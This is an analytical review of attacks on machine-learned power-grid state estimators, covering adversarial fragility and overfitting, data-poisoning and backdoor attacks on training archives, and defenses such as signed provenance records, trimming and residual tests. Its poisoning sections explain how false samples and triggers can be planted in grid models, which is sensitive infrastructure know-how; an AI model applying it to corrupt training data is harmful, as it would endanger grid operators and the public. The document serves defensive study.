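Overfitting can make a learned estimator easier to mislead, but the known mechanism requires errors in the labels or noise in the readings. None of the attack experiments on state estimators tests whether this mechanism explains the results. The claim is still common. Hou and colleagues list overfitting among the weaknesses that could make learned estimators targets for cyberattacks, but they attacked a single network and did not report its training error, so readers can't tell whether it overfitted. Two other problems can produce much the same behavior. The training data may leave part of the estimator's response undetermined, or the state may depend so sensitively on the readings that even a perfect estimator would be easy to mislead. More data of the same kind can fix overfitting but not either of these problems.

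### From a label error to a fragile estimator

In the two-bus grid, one can write any linear estimator as

θ̂₂ = a·u + b·s, where u = (z₂ − z₁)/2 and s = (z₁ + z₂)/2

Here u is the consistent part of the readings and contains the information about the state, while s is the inconsistent part and contains only meter noise. The correct values are a = 0.1 and b = 0, which are the WLS weights in another form.

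Suppose the training set has only two samples, both taken at the same load, with labels that are wrong by 0.002 rad in opposite directions:

| Sample | u | s | True angle (rad) | Label (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +0.001 | −0.100 | −0.098 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.100 | −0.102 |

An exact fit has to satisfy

−a + 0.001b = −0.098

−a − 0.001b = −0.102

The only solution is a = 0.1 and b = 2, which gives the readings weights of (0.95, 1.05). This is the fragile estimator, whose estimate can be shifted by 0.04 rad by changing each reading by 0.02. The samples differ only by 0.002 in s, but their labels differ by 0.004 rad, so the fit gives s a large weight. A label error of 0.002 rad can therefore lead to an estimation error twenty times larger. WLS would miss both labels by 0.002 rad, so training on squared error selects the fragile weights instead.

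The signs of the label errors matter. If both labels had been too high or both too low, b would be 0 and only a would be slightly off. With random signs, b is equally likely to be 2, 0, 0 or −2, which gives it a standard deviation of about 1.4. More generally, if ηᵢ is the label error of sample i and s is uncorrelated with u, least squares gives

b = Σᵢ sᵢηᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ²

With N samples, the numerator has a typical size of σ_η σ_s √N and the denominator is about N σ_s², where σ_η and σ_s are the typical sizes of the label error and of s. The spread of b is therefore

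σ_η / (σ_s √N)

With the numbers above, this is 1.4 for 2 samples and 0.02 for 10,000.

If an attacker can change each reading by up to ε, the worst error is ε times the larger of |a| and |b|. The estimator is no easier to mislead than WLS as long as b stays below 0.1, and here about 400 samples are enough for that. Realistic meter noise helps even more. If each meter has its usual error of 0.02, s has a typical size of 0.014, and the spread of b is only 0.1 with two samples. Overfitting is dangerous in this grid only if the labels are wrong, the samples are few, and the training readings have almost no noise.

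Overfitting can do more harm on a larger grid because the readings can disagree in more directions, and a linear fit gives each direction its own coefficient, b. The 118-bus system has 373 such directions. With 10,000 samples, label errors of 0.002 rad and meter errors of 0.02, the fitted label errors would typically move one estimated angle by 0.0004 rad under ordinary noise. A crafted change of 0.02 to every reading would move that angle by about 0.007 rad, a weakness that testing on noisy data would hardly reveal.

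Flexible networks also benefit less from a large training set. A linear estimator uses the same b everywhere, so label errors average out over all 10,000 samples. A network whose slope can change between neighboring samples may fit each small group separately, and then each group behaves more like the two-sample case.

### What memorized label errors do

In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved that memorized label errors can make most inputs vulnerable to attack. They considered classifiers, which assign inputs to categories, and data that mostly lie in small clusters with one correct category each. With enough samples and a fraction of the training labels flipped at random, every cluster probably contains a mislabeled sample. For 100 equally common clusters and 1% of labels flipped, their formula gives about 76,000 samples for a 95% chance of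 this. A classifier that fits the training data perfectly is wrong at each mislabeled sample, so an attacker can make it misclassify any other input in the same cluster by moving that input to the mislabeled sample.

Overfitting can make a network easier to attack without noticeably raising its ordinary test error. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on 4,000 noisy copies of two images of digits, with some labels flipped, until it made no training errors. In one setting, the test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while the error under attack rose sharply. The network learned the correct labels first. The attack succeeded less often after 20 iterations, when the network had not yet fitted the flipped labels, than after 160. But they stress that removing wrong labels does not by itself make a network robust.

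A follow-up, *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), strengthened the theorem and found that naturally occurring label mistakes did less harm than uniformly random ones. This is mildly reassuring for state estimation, where many label errors are systematic. A meter that always reads high shifts the labels of similar training examples in the same direction, so the estimator learns a consistent error rather than abrupt changes between similar inputs.

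The theorem does not carry over directly to regression, the estimation of continuous quantities such as voltages. A flipped label replaces one category with another, whereas memorizing a label that is wrong by 0.002 rad makes the estimate wrong by only 0.002 rad at that sample. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved a regression counterpart. They grouped estimators by δ, the largest gap they leave between any training label and the estimate, and calculated the best possible error under attack for each group. Compared with an unrestricted estimator, the squared error gains a term that depends on

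(|ξᵢ| − δ)²

where ξᵢ is the largest label error among the training samples within the attacker's reach, and the term is zero if δ exceeds it. An estimator that leaves gaps as large as the largest label errors therefore pays no penalty, while one that fits every label exactly does. With 100 samples in reach, the largest Gaussian label error is nearly three times the typical one, so typical errors of 0.002 rad would cost at least about 0.005 rad. Real networks can do worse because they may overshoot between samples, as the two-sample fit does.

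More data can hurt an estimator that fits every label, because an attacker can then shift an input to more points with wrong labels. In one of Peng and Yang's simulations, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 reduced an ordinary smoothing method's error under attack from 0.19 to 0.12, but raised the error of a method that fits every label from 1.23 to 2.25. The two-bus estimator improves with more data because it has only two weights and cannot fit thousands of wrong labels individually.

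Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of 300 cars from their weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, its median error on other cars rose by 14%, while its error under attack more than doubled. The increase was smaller when they used all the features. This is good evidence that the effect occurs in real regression data, but the theory assumes that inputs spread over the whole input space. Grid readings lie near the surface of consistent measurements, so it is unclear how many training samples a given attack can reach.

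Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, found a starker result for linear regression with more parameters than samples. When fitting noisy labels exactly does not harm ordinary accuracy, the ordinary error shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but the error under attack grows without limit. If the labels contain no noise, a model that fits them exactly stays robust.

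Fitting noise does not always ruin robustness. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that linear classifiers trained on attacked inputs can overfit noisy labels and still be nearly optimal under moderate attacks. This is compatible with the theorem by Sanyal and colleagues, which assumes a mislabeled sample close to almost every input. That becomes unlikely when the samples lie far apart in a high-dimensional space.

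### Model size, sample size and adversarial training

The *Lipschitz constant* of an estimator is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its inputs that caused it, so it measures how steep the estimator can get. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model that fits its training labels more closely than their noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

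√(N·d / k)

for N samples, d inputs and k parameters. The full bound also includes a factor for how far the fit goes below the noise level. The result concerns regression, so it applies to state estimation more directly than most of this literature. For 10,000 samples and 117 inputs, about the size of Hou and colleagues' data set, a network with 10,000 parameters would have to be around eleven times as steep as the minimum for one with 1.2 million.

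Small networks that fit noise must therefore be steep, but Hao and Zhang's result shows that large ones can be steep too. The theorem also requires inputs that vary in many dimensions in a well-behaved way. Bubeck and Sellke hope that a smaller effective dimension can replace d when the data lie near a surface, and they call their application to real images highly speculative. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the inputs and concludes that about as many parameters as samples may be enough for a smooth fit. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), researchers have since extended the law to the loss functions common in classification.

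"Noise level" here means how much the correct label varies among samples with the same inputs. In state estimation it is above zero even if every label is exact, because noisy meters can give the same readings for slightly different states. In the two-bus grid with meter errors of 0.02, the readings leave the angle uncertain by about 0.0014 rad. A network whose training error is below that has started to fit noise. Developers who know their meters' accuracy can estimate the noise level and compare it with the training error. In distribution grids with few meters, very different states can produce the same readings, so an overfitted network has much more to memorize.

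Robustness can require more data than accuracy does. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification task with two overlapping Gaussian clouds in which a single sample is enough for 99% accuracy. To withstand changes of a fixed size to every input, however, any learning method needs a number of samples that grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. In a second task, where each input is either +1 or −1, rounding the inputs removes the extra requirement. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, also reports that the gap between the data needed for robustness and for accuracy depends on the distribution of the data.

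The result from Schmidt and colleagues concerns classification, and regression theory suggests the opposite. Peng and Yang had earlier shown that, for a smooth relation, the lowest achievable error under attack is of the order of the ordinary error plus a term that depends only on the size of the attack. This term reflects the steepness of the true relation, and more data cannot remove it. In that setting, robustness needs no more samples than accuracy, apart from constant factors. The classification result is therefore weak support for the claim that a robust state estimator needs a much larger training set.

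Overfitting is easiest to see in *adversarial training*, which trains a model on inputs altered, within a set limit, to make its error as large as possible. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used it on image classifiers in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On a standard collection of small photographs, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the error rate on attacked test images rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Changing the size of the network did not prevent these increases.

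The work discussed here includes no comparable experiment on state estimators, but there is related theory for regression. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) proves that when a model has more parameters than training samples, adversarial training with a small enough perturbation budget still fits every label exactly. At a certain budget, the solution abruptly changes to a different kind. A model trained with a very small budget may therefore memorize label errors just as it would without adversarial training.

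### Faults that resemble overfitting

An estimator can be fragile without memorizing its training data. Noise-free training readings leave b undetermined, so gradient training never changes it. Suppose training in the two-bus grid starts from the weights (0.5, 0.7), which correspond to a = 0.2 and b = 1.2. Training moves a to 0.1 and leaves b at 1.2. The final weights are (0.55, 0.65), and changing both readings by 0.02 can shift the estimated angle by 0.024 rad. Training on a million samples with perfect labels would give the same result, with zero error on both the training and test sets.

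Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that the same thing happens in simple neural networks. If all the training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, gradient training never changes the parts of the first-layer weights that point out of that subspace. Those parts keep their random starting values, and the network responds strongly to changes in those directions. The effect grows with the share of directions that the data leave out. That share is about three quarters in the DC approximation of the 118-bus system. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the effect.

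Melamed and colleagues studied classifiers, but their argument that these weights stay unchanged does not depend on the loss function, so it should also hold for regression. It applies only approximately to AC readings, because they lie on a curved surface.

The third possibility is that the true relation between the readings and the state is steep. In the two-bus grid at a flow of 1.0 p.u., a consistent change of 0.02 in the readings moves the true angle by only 0.002 rad. Under the AC equations, the same change at a flow of 9.95, just below the line's theoretical limit, moves it by about 0.022 rad, and an accurate estimator must respond just as strongly. Numerical analysts call such a problem *ill-conditioned*. No operator would load a line this heavily, but missing meters can cause the same difficulty at ordinary loads. If the voltage at an unmetered bus differs by 0.04 p.u. between two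 states but the readings differ by only 0.001, any estimator that gets both states right must change its voltage estimate by 0.04 when the readings change by 0.001.

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, analyzed this problem for networks that reconstruct images, such as medical scans, from too few measurements. They proved that a network of any architecture becomes unstable if it accurately recovers two different images that produce nearly the same measurements. They also showed that a network can become more accurate than established methods by giving up stability, and that larger gains in accuracy bring greater instability. Random noise can also trigger these failures. Training may also fail to find the best possible reconstruction. They distinguish this failure from overfitting because it arises from measurements that do not determine the image.

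### What the attack experiments support

Afrin and Ardakanian's comparison of three estimators is the best evidence for a link between overfitting and fragility in state estimation. The stacked network was the most accurate on clean data but had the largest errors under attack. The difference is probably real, because changes crafted on the same convolutional network left the stacked network with three to four times the error of either other estimator.

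Overfitting is nevertheless an unlikely explanation. The stacked network was extremely accurate on days that were not in its training data, whereas ordinary overfitting would make the error much larger on new data than on training data. The training data also contained almost no noise to memorize, so the theorems about memorized noise hardly apply. The labels were exact solutions of the power-flow equations, and the readings were inexact mainly because the summed smart-meter data left out losses in the low-voltage networks. The nearest-neighbor estimator also had smaller errors than the stacked network under the plain attack, even though it stores its training samples.

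An undetermined response fits the facts better, and the stacked design may have made this problem worse. The design feeds the estimates of three 13-layer networks into a linear regression. On clean data the three estimates are presumably almost identical, so many combinations of regression weights fit equally well. Weights of 5, −4 and 0 would work as well as three equal weights, but if an attack made the first two estimates differ by 0.1, the output would be off by a further 0.4. Afrin and Ardakanian do not report the regression weights, so this remains a guess. The network may also have gained accuracy by becoming less stable, as in Gottschling and colleagues' analysis.

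The comparison did not control for how much each estimator relied on each input. The plain attack's uniform change of 0.11 is about 11% of nominal for a voltage in per unit, but it could be negligible for a load in kilowatts. A network that relied mainly on the voltage meters would lose more accuracy than one that relied on the loads, whether or not it overfitted. The estimators also differed in architecture, and a single gradient step comes closer to the worst case for some networks than for others.

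Oberließen's training runs gave differing results on real measurements, which is a further hint. Such differences would be expected if the simulated data did not fully determine the estimator's responses and the random starting weights determined the rest. However, those tests involved no attack, and errors in the grid model could also have contributed to the differences.

### What a controlled experiment would vary

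To separate the causes, researchers would train one architecture on one grid and change the label errors, the meter noise in the training readings, the number of samples and the length of training one at a time. Each setting would need many training runs, since robustness may differ between them. The attack should use the model's own gradient over several steps, with a budget for each reading based on that meter's accuracy. Applying the same budget to WLS would show how much of the error comes from the grid itself, at least where there are enough meters for WLS to work. The expected effects on the attacked error differ:

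| Change to the experiment | Overfitting | Undetermined response | Ill-conditioned problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| More samples of the same kind | Falls, but can rise if the network fits every label | No change | No change |
| Exact labels instead of noisy ones | Falls | No change | No change |
| Shorter training | Falls | Little change | Falls only if estimates become less accurate |
| Realistic noise in the training readings | Usually falls | Falls | Falls only if estimates become less accurate |
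| An additional, well-placed meter | May rise | May rise | Falls |

Adding a meter can resolve an ambiguity about the state, but it also gives the estimator another weight to fit and the attacker another reading to alter. In the linear regression simulations in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022), adding features made models steadily less robust when the change to each input was limited separately, as it is under a perturbation budget for meters. When only the total change was limited, larger models were more robust.

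In a smaller version of the experiment, researchers could save copies of a network at intervals during training and attack each one, as Peng and Yang did with their fuel-economy network. If the error under attack rose late in training while the ordinary test error stayed flat, overfitting would be the likely cause. If the error under attack was high from the start and hardly changed, they should look at the training readings and meter placement instead.

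## What happens if an attacker can alter the training data?

An attacker who alters the training data can make an estimator give wrong results even when every live reading is correct, and the errors last until someone retrains it on clean data. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on poisoning a learned state estimator, so the case for concern is based on how regression works and on experiments with other grid software, some of which are only loosely relevant.

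### Two nested problems

In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker chooses a set of false samples Dₚ, and the operator then trains on them together with the clean samples D꜀:

choose Dₚ to maximize A(w\*), where w\* minimizes L(w; D꜀ ∪ Dₚ)

Here w is the model's weights, L is the training loss, and A is the attacker's measure of harm, such as the error on heavy-load evenings. This is a bilevel problem, because the operator's minimization is nested inside the attacker's maximization. Solving it takes a lot of computation, because the attacker can learn the effect of a change to the data only by retraining the model or approximating the retraining. An attack on a trained model needs only a gradient, since the weights are already fixed.

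NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning attacks on machine learning by their goal. An *availability attack* degrades the model on all inputs. A *targeted attack* changes its output for a few chosen inputs, and a *backdoor attack* makes it fail whenever a hidden pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In state estimation, an availability attack would raise the ordinary test error. A targeted attack might hide an overload on one cable on winter evenings. An estimator with a backdoor would stay accurate until the trigger appeared in its readings, so the attacker would normally need to alter live readings as well.

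NIST also describes attackers who control the training inputs but not the labels. But if the operator of a state estimator computes labels by running WLS on stored readings, anyone who falsifies the readings changes the labels too.

### One false sample among a hundred

Consider the simplest estimator for the two-bus grid, which multiplies the flow p by a single weight: θ̂₂ = w × p. Training on squared error gives

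w = Σ pᵢθᵢ / Σ pᵢ²

Suppose 100 clean samples have a mean squared flow of 1. The two sums are −10 and 100, so w has the correct value of −0.1. The attacker then adds one false sample with the sign of its angle reversed.

| False sample | Sums | Fitted weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 / 100 | −0.1000 | 0% |
| Flow 1, angle +0.1 | −9.9 / 101 | −0.0980 | 2.0% |
| Flow 3, angle +0.3 | −9.1 / 109 | −0.0835 | 16.5% |

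A false sample at flow p whose label is wrong by r shifts the weight by p·r / (Σ pᵢ² + p²), where the sum covers the clean samples. A sample at an extreme flow therefore has more influence on the fit than one at a typical flow, which statisticians call *leverage*. Among 10,000 clean samples, a single false one at flow 3 would cause an error of less than 0.2%. A hundred of them would again cause an error of 16.5%, while making up only about 1% of the data.

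A neural network can change its estimates at heavy load without changing them elsewhere, so only the genuine samples nearby offset a false sample there. If the training set has three genuine samples near flow 3, with angles of −0.3, and the attacker adds one with +0.3, the average label there becomes −0.15. The network could then estimate half the true angle at heavy load, but its average test error would hardly change because heavy load is rare.

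A false sample has the most leverage where there are no genuine data. Suppose the estimator uses both meters and the clean training readings contain no noise, so the flow and injection readings always sum to zero. The attacker adds one sample with readings of 1.001 and −0.999 and a label of −0.098. No clean sample contradicts it, so however many clean samples there are, an exact fit gives the weights (0.95, 1.05). The fragile estimator described earlier has these same weights and overreacts when the meters disagree.

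The result is a crude backdoor that is triggered when the meters disagree, and a noise-free test set would not reveal it. Gradient training gives some protection because it would need a great many passes to fit such a small disagreement. Realistic meter noise protects much better. With noise of 0.02 in 100 clean samples, the same false sample has practically no effect.

### Where an estimator's training data come from

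The residual test checks readings as they arrive in the control room. Most training data either never go through that test or can be changed afterward.

| Source of training data | What an attacker could alter | Gap in the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of past readings and estimates | Stored readings or labels | The test ran before the change |
| Simulator | Line data, load profiles or exported files | Simulated samples fit the simulator's own grid model, even if it is wrong |
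| Smart-meter feeds | Customers' load records | Few other meters can contradict them |
| Outside vendor | Samples or a finished model | The buyer may not see the original data |
| Periodic retraining | Recent operating data | Consistent false readings pass the test |

Attackers may be able to alter simulated training data as well as meter readings. According to Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, developers of learned grid software commonly generate samples in MATPOWER, a simulator that runs in MATLAB, and then transfer them to Python for training. They consider this transfer a weak point but describe no case of anyone exploiting it. Developers of learned estimators, such as Falas and colleagues, often rely on simulated data too.

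Customers' equipment is harder to protect than a developer's computer. *False Data Injection Attacks on Data-Driven Algorithms in Smart Grids* reports that small power sources on the consumer side often depend on internet-connected devices with weak network defenses. Moshtagh and colleagues use load records only to simulate new loads for training, but even then a falsified record can change which grid conditions the model is trained to treat as normal.

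Vendors are another source of risk. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) assumes that an attacker can access the training data or the supply chain, and that compromised devices contribute data to training. NIST warns that a supplier's model can also contain malicious changes that did not come from its data, and says that designing models to withstand such attacks is a critical open problem.

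Security audits may not check for tampering with training data. Kulothungan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Problem Solving for Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, write that traditional assessments seldom examine where training data or pre-trained models came from. They rate IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems, as having no coverage of attacks on machine learning. They use these ratings to promote their own framework, which gets top marks in every category. Still, the gap they describe is plausible, since most of these standards were written for networks and conventional software.

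### How false readings enter the archive

An attacker may not need access to the training data to corrupt it. If false readings pass the residual test during operation, the utility may store them as ordinary historical data and train on them months later. Their effect depends on which meters the network uses.

In the earlier example, false data injection moved the WLS estimate from −0.10 to −0.12 rad. If the network is trained on data from the same meters, its archive now contains a flow of 1.2 with a label of −0.12. That pair misstates the grid's actual state at the time, but it still fits the physical relationship between flow and angle, so the fitted weight stays at −0.1.

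If the network instead takes its input from a separate sensor that the attacker did not alter, the archive pairs the true flow of 1.0 with a label of −0.12. If 10% of otherwise typical samples are altered this way, the fitted weight becomes −0.102, an error of 2%. The separate sensor would protect the live estimate, but the false labels would still distort the next version of the network.

Errors can build up if an operator uses the network's own past estimates as labels. Suppose an attacker inflates its live input by 20% for a tenth of every month. The archive later receives corrected readings from the billing system, but keeps the old estimates. Each month's retraining then multiplies the weight by

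0.9 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02

and after a year the estimated angles are 27% too large. With labels from WLS on separate meters and the same monthly attack, the error would stay at 2%. Even without an attack, a network trained on its own estimates can't correct its existing mistakes.

The size of the retraining set also matters. Elsherif and colleagues adapted their networks to a new grid layout with a tenth as many samples as they used in the original training, so a single false sample would make up ten times as large a share of the retraining set.

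Similar feedback affects attack detectors. NIST describes detectors for industrial control systems that engineers retrain on operating data to keep up with gradual changes in a plant. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during the training period so that a later attack looks normal. *Robust Graph Autoencoder Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) reports that existing detectors' detection rates fell by up to 9% to 29% when undetected attacks in the training data were labeled "benign." These detectors classify readings rather than estimate states, but the same error in archived data could affect an estimator.

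The real cases NIST lists also involved continual retraining. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems accepted data from the public, unlike a utility's archive. NIST notes that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training.

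### What the nearest experiments measured

*Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on machine learning in power systems and finds notably less research on poisoning than on evasion, which it attributes to a common assumption that training is secure. The review discusses nine studies of evasion and eight of poisoning, too few to measure the gap. The poisoning studies cover load forecasting, energy pricing, power plant output, theft detection and other security functions, but none attacks a learned state estimator.

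The following year, Agah, Li and Mohammadi tested optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest way for generators to meet demand within the grid's limits. Like state estimation, it uses the power-flow equations, and researchers have trained neural networks to replace the slow conventional solver. The experiment used 200 simulated samples of a 200-bus grid in the DC approximation. The attacker knew the data and roughly knew the neural network's design, and could change each load in the training data by up to 75%.

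The study compared three designs. The first penalizes violations of the grid's limits during training, the second repairs its solutions step by step, and the third maps its output directly into the permitted range.

| Design | Gap from the optimum, clean | Gap from the optimum, poisoned | Average violation, clean | Average violation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.114 | 2.204 | 0.06 | 29.95 |
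| Repair | 0.017 | 2.773 | 0.10 | 33.26 |
| Direct mapping | 0.038 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 |

The direct mapping guaranteed a physically permitted answer even after poisoning, but that answer was about three times as far from the optimum as before. By analogy, an estimator built to always satisfy the power-flow equations could still return the wrong state.

The size of the errors is weak evidence of what a realistic attack would do. Anyone comparing a load with its own history would notice that it had fallen by three quarters, although Agah and colleagues argue that changes of 75% were hard to notice because most of the input values were small. They also seem to have altered every sample, and they did not test random changes of the same size. The networks may have been unusually sensitive to begin with, because there were only 200 samples for a 200-bus grid.

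*Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2023) models periodic retraining better. It studies *edge computing*, in which small computers near the equipment process data locally. The attack targeted a linear regression that predicts a power plant's hourly output from temperature, pressure, humidity and exhaust vacuum. The regression retrained as new batches arrived from a set of 9,568 real records. The attacker knew the type of model and could see the current batch, but did not know the model's weights.

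On 1,125 samples, with all values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the most damaging attack raised the mean squared error from 0.0035 to 0.018 when it poisoned 5% of the samples, and to 0.049 at 20%. The typical error rose from about 6% of the output range to 13% and 22%. This attack altered the samples that the current model predicted worst. An established attack without this selection raised the error almost as much, to 0.016 at 5% and 0.041 at 20%, so most of the damage came from how the attacker altered the samples rather than which ones it chose.

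Two choices by Zhu and colleagues made the attack easier. They let the altered inputs take any value in the full range, which gives false samples high leverage. They also had each new batch replace the old one, so no earlier clean data diluted the false samples. An estimator trained on several years of data would be harder to shift. Their model has four inputs and one output, with no equations linking the output to other measurements, so its error rates can't be applied to a state estimator. The experiment is still good evidence that a regression retrained on recent data can become much less accurate when a small share of the data is false.

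Backdoor experiments have used more realistic grids, but for tasks other than state estimation. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (Bai, Wang and Li, 2022) trained models to identify which of 86 line locations in a simulated 68-bus grid had a fault. It altered 10% of the training samples, about 130, by changing a single input value and relabeling the fault as being at location 1. The trained models then placed the fault at location 1 in more than 98% of test samples given the same input change. Accuracy on unaltered samples fell by only 0.04% for a simple neural network and 1.81% for a convolutional one, so both would probably have passed a normal acceptance test.

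In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) used poisoned data to plant a backdoor in a forecasting model that, like a state estimator, returns continuous values instead of categories. The model predicts the output of solar panels and other small power sources, and an optimizer uses the predictions to run a distribution grid. In voltage control, averaged over four test grids, the backdoor raised the share of voltage violations from 0.12% to 0.80%. The optimizer's result, which combined power losses and penalties for violations, went from 11% to 87% worse than the best possible. On clean inputs, the backdoored model's forecasts were almost as accurate as an unaltered model's. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data did no better than chance at spotting the poisoned data.

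Chen and colleagues describe this as a black-box attack, in which the attacker has no access to the model's design or training. But their method trains the forecasting model together with the program that generates the trigger, and changes the weight of individual samples during training. A dishonest vendor could do this, but not an outsider who only has access to an archive. The results are therefore most relevant to a utility that buys a finished model.

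### Provenance records and signed archives

Official guidance focuses on knowing where data came from and whether anyone has changed them. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is for organizations that use AI, including operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends keeping a cryptographically signed, append-only record of where data originated and how they changed, with each revision signed by whoever made it. To detect tampering in storage or transit, it recommends hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. It also advises organizations to check data sets before accepting them, consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data, and revalidate a model whenever new data enter it.

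A useful record for a state estimator would link every training sample to its meters, the version of the line data, the switching layout and the software that computed the label. If an investigator later found that someone had tampered with a meter for three months, the operator could remove the affected samples and retrain. Hashing the files before they leave the simulator and checking the hashes before training would close the gap that Agah, Li and Mohammadi identified, provided the attacker could not also replace the stored hashes.

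A signature proves who supplied the data and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they were true. False readings that entered the archive through normal operation would carry valid signatures.

Performance tests have a similar limitation, because randomly splitting a poisoned archive puts false labels in the test set too. NIST considers availability attacks usually detectable through standard performance measures, but detecting one in this case requires a separate reference set that the attacker could not reach, such as measurements from a temporary field campaign.

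### Trimming and physical checks

Another defense is to reduce the influence of suspicious samples during training. NIST lists trimmed losses among these methods, and Jagielski and colleagues proposed a version for regression in 2018. Their algorithm fits the model, sets aside the samples with the largest errors, refits on the rest, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

This works on the single false sample in the earlier example. The first fit gives w = −0.0835, which predicts −0.25 rad at a flow of 3. That prediction is 0.55 rad from the false label of +0.3 rad, while predictions for the clean samples are off by only 0.0165 rad per unit of flow. Discarding the sample with the largest error and refitting restores w to −0.1.

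But the operator has to choose how many samples to discard. If the attacker adds ten copies of the false sample and the operator discards five, the other five remain and w settles at −0.038, a 62% error. Discarding too many removes genuine data. If the 100 typical samples included one genuine reading at a flow of 8, where the linear relation understates the angle, that reading would have the largest error and trimming would remove it first. A neural network needs samples like this to learn how the relation curves at heavy load.

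The power-flow equations offer a more specific check, because in state estimation they relate each label to its readings. An angle of +0.3 rad implies a flow of −3, but the false sample has a flow of +3, and this mismatch of 6 p.u. would exceed any reasonable tolerance. The equations do not provide the same check for fault localization. Bai and colleagues designed their altered measurements to satisfy physical limits and the power-flow equations, and could then attach a false fault location that those equations do not rule out. A physical check should therefore protect state labels better than fault labels.

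The check still leaves two openings. The false sample with readings of 1.001 and −0.999 and a label of −0.098 passes because each reading is only about 0.02 from the value its label implies, which is ordinary meter error. Noise in the training readings is a better defense against that sample than a stricter check would be.

An attacker can also use false but physically possible samples that obey the equations exactly and make unusual conditions look common. Suppose one meter measures the total load of two buses, and the far bus draws half of it on average. If 10% of the training samples give the far bus 90% of the load, with voltages to match, the network learns to assign it 54%. Live readings can't correct this estimate because only the total has a meter.

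Physical checks also depend on an up-to-date grid model. After an unrecorded switching operation, genuine samples fail the checks because the grid model still has the old layout. An automatic filter would then delete the first samples from the new layout and keep the network trained on the old one.

More generally, NIST reports that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless further assumptions are made about the attack. In a grid archive, a rare pattern of readings paired with an unusual state could be a planted trigger or a real outage. Operators can help tell the two apart by holding suspicious samples for review and comparing them with breaker logs, maintenance records and readings from nearby meters. This takes staff time and helps only if the attacker has not also altered those records.

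## Can operators detect manipulated measurements?

Operators can detect many manipulations by checking the learned estimate against the meter readings, if they have a grid model and enough meters. No check of this kind can detect false readings that fit another possible state of the grid. Operators need information from outside the current readings to catch those.

### Testing the estimate that the operator will use

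The result of a residual test depends on which estimate the operator tests. In the two-bus grid, an attacker who changes the readings from 1.00 and −1.00 to 1.02 and −0.98 moves the fragile estimator's angle from −0.10 to −0.06 rad.

If the operator runs WLS on the same readings and tests the WLS estimate, the statistic is 2, below the limit of 3.84. The test raises no alarm, and the WLS estimate is correct. But the operator is relying on the learned estimate of −0.06 rad. That angle implies readings of 0.60 and −0.60, which leaves residuals of 0.42 and −0.38. These are 21 and 19 times the typical meter error, so the statistic for the learned estimate is 21² + 19² = 802.

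| Readings (flow, injection) | WLS estimate (rad) | Statistic for WLS estimate | Fragile estimate (rad) | Statistic for fragile estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, −1.00 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1.02, −0.98 | −0.10 | 2 | −0.06 | 802 |
| 1.20, −1.00 | −0.11 | 50 | +0.09 | 20,050 |
| 1.20, −1.20 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |

In the DC approximation, a simple formula connects the two statistics. If x̂ is the WLS estimate and x is the learned one, then

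J(x) = J(x̂) + (x − x̂)ᵀ HᵀWH (x − x̂)

The first term measures how far the readings disagree with one another, and the second measures how far the learned estimate is from the WLS estimate. In the example they are 2 and 800. An operator who tests only the readings gets the first term and misses nearly all of the discrepancy. To detect the rest, the operator has to put the learned estimate back through the measurement equations and compare the results with the readings.

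An alarm from this check shows that the estimate is wrong, but not that anyone has tampered with the readings. The fragile estimator's statistic is always 401 times the WLS statistic, so ordinary meter noise would push it above 3.84 about 92% of the time, and the operator would find out that the estimator was unusable long before an attack. Even a good learned estimator differs slightly from WLS, and a harmless difference of 0.002 rad adds 2 to the statistic. The operator should set the alarm limit from the estimator's results on clean data, because the standard chi-square limit assumes a WLS estimate.

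### A grid model and enough meters

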